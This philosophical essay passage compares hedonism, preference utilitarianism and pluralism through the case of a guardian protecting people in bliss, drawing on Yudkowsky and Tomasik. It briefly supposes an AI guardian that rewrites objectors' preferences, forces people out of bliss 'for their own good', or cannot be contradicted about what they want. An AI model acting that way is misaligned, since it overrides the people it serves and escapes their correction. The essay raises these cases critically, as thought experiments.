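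Hedonism about value is easy to confuse with psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately act only for the sake of their own pleasure. Consider a guardian whose happiness is at −2. She could choose bliss, but she stays at her post to protect 900 other people whose happiness is at 10. If her motive is what it seems to be, psychological hedonism is false. Yet she might still be a hedonist about value, since she gives up her own pleasure to produce more of it for others.

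Her sacrifice therefore can't show that anything besides pleasure is good. Yudkowsky similarly says that someone can care whether other people are happy while valuing only happiness. He adds that this concern for others would be hard to explain if we helped them only for the warm glow it gives us.

A psychological hedonist will answer that the guardian stays for the warm glow, or to avoid guilt. Yudkowsky replies that a result of an action need not be the reason for it. If he takes a painkiller while writing an article, he will feel less pain, but he may have taken it mainly to finish the article. Suppose we offered the guardian a pill that would make her happy and certain that everyone was safe, though the gate would be unguarded. If she refused, she would seem to care about their safety and not only about her own feelings.

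Pleasure might explain even the guardian's refusal to take the pill. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the experience machine. The guardian might refuse because the thought of taking the pill distresses her now, much as people avoid the dentist although they would feel better afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that such feelings probably have some influence, but finds no evidence that they explain most refusals.

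One commenter under Yudkowsky's post went further and said that when somebody values a thing that others do not, valuing it must make him happy. On that view, nothing a guardian did could count as evidence against psychological hedonism, because "happiness" would just mean whatever motivated her.

### Guardians and preferences

Two main alternatives to hedonism are preference theories, in which the goal is to give people what they want, and pluralism. They lead to different answers to the tests above.

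| Theory | Keep someone awake in a safe universe? | Replace people with hedonium? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | Yes, if it increases total pleasure |
| Preference theory | Yes, if people want it strongly enough | Only if it satisfies more preferences than it frustrates |
| Pluralism | Yes, if knowledge or freedom is worth the lost pleasure | Only if the extra pleasure outweighs everything else that is lost |

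Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, introduces preference utilitarianism with a universe of only two beings. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy's wish is twice as strong as Chris's, it is better that nobody builds the towers. Preference utilitarianism extends this weighing to every being with preferences. Tomasik compares it to the Golden Rule. He does not always want others to make him happier, but he does want them to respect his preferences, so he should respect theirs.

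A preference utilitarian can easily explain why we want guardians. If people want someone to keep watch, that is a reason to have a guardian, whether or not it makes anyone happier. People who refuse bliss also have some protection, because forcing them into it would frustrate a strong preference. But this protection is limited, because if enough other people wanted an unwilling guardian to stay at her post, their combined preferences would outweigh hers, just as a gain in total happiness could.

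A powerful guardian could also change what people want. The AI in "Welcome to Heaven" would alter the preferences of everyone who objected to bliss, and afterwards nobody's wishes would be frustrated. A preference utilitarian can answer that people's earlier wishes still count. Even then, the guardian might create trillions of minds that wanted only for the stars to keep shining, which would happen anyway. If satisfied preferences simply add up, these minds would be the preference theorist's version of hedonium.

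It is also unclear which systems have preferences. Tomasik is willing to give a thermostat a tiny amount of moral weight, though he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. A guardian that feels nothing is far more complex than a thermostat. If its goals count as preferences and there are thousands of copies of it, their preference for building more defences might outweigh the preferences of the happy beings they protect. Tomasik says we could avoid this by counting only beings with thoughts and feelings, but that would bring preference theory closer to hedonism.

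Some preferences seem to have no limit. Tomasik imagines a person who would not accept one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. A frightened citizen might refuse to accept any risk of invasion, whatever the benefit. If we took his refusal literally, it would outweigh everyone else's wishes and all resources would go into defence. Tomasik would treat such preferences as extremely strong but finite. This is sensible, though it means overriding what the person says.

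People in bliss have no opinion about an asteroid they have never heard of, so most preference utilitarians would ask what those people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Tomasik accepts that there are many ways to work this out, which may give very different answers. Whoever chose the method would have great power over people who could not object.

Tomasik considers looking inside the brain for an answer, comparing a decision to an election in which groups of neurons vote. Suppose most of your neurons would accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a day at an amusement park, but you say no. His intuition is that nobody should kick you. Outsiders may understand your mind less well than you do, and the power to overrule you could corrupt whoever held it. It would also be very hard to contradict a guardian that claimed to know how the neurons of blissful beings voted.

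Tomasik has strong intuitions on both sides, but thinks he may end up closer to a preference view based on what people would want if they were better informed. Such a view fits our wish for guardians better than hedonism does, but it leaves the guardian to decide what the people in its care would want.

### Guardians and a plurality of goods

Yudkowsky lists art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among the things he values for their own sake. A pluralist, who values several things in this way, may think a guardian has a better life than the people she protects, because she knows what the world is like, makes real choices and may have good friends among the other guardians. Adeimantus complained that Plato's guardians got nothing out of the city, but in a city of uniform bliss a pluralist might feel sorrier for the people being protected than for the guardians.

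The difficulty is deciding how much each good is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of life is worth its happiness plus 3 units if the person is in touch with reality. A year of alert life at a happiness of 9 is then worth 12, more than the 10 of a year in bliss. A year of real life in prison at −5 is worth −2, so the prisoner would be better off in bliss. Someone with this view would stay awake in a safe universe but would choose the machine over De Brigard's prison. Rowland calls such a view "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism" and thinks many people hold it.

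But if engineers discovered a bliss worth 1,000 units, the 3 units for reality would hardly matter. The pluralist would send almost everyone into bliss, just as a hedonist would. She can avoid this by saying that each extra unit of pleasure is worth less than the one before. She could also follow Yudkowsky, who thinks a joy has its full value only when it responds to something real.

One way to express his idea is to multiply happiness by contact with reality instead of adding them. Pleasure without any contact would then be worth nothing, however intense. But pain without contact would also count for nothing, so a person in agony inside a simulation would not be badly off at all, which is very hard to believe. A pluralist could apply the rule only to pleasure, but she would have to explain why illusion removes the value of pleasure without making suffering any less bad.

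Guardians could also misuse a list of goods. A guardian that was sure living in reality is valuable might force people out of bliss for their own good. Yudkowsky acknowledges that moralists have often gone wrong by caring about things other than happiness, and gives laws against oral sex as an example. A pluralist who includes freedom on her list has a reason to let people choose bliss, but must then decide how much freedom is worth when people use it to give up all their other goods.

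Pluralism alone does not protect anyone from replacement either. A guardian whose task is to maximise the total of knowledge, friendship and pleasure could replace a planet of good poets with a planet of better ones. Protecting the poets requires a further belief that there are limits on what anyone may do to a person for the sake of a larger total. Rawls and Nozick defended such limits by appealing to the separateness of persons. A hedonist about value could accept them too, though she would no longer be a strict maximiser.

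These limits also restrict how a guardian can defend people. If it may never sacrifice anyone, it might have to let a whole planet die when it could have saved everyone else by killing one innocent person. Many people would allow an exception in an emergency of that size. But people in bliss would have to leave it to the guardian to decide when there was such an emergency.
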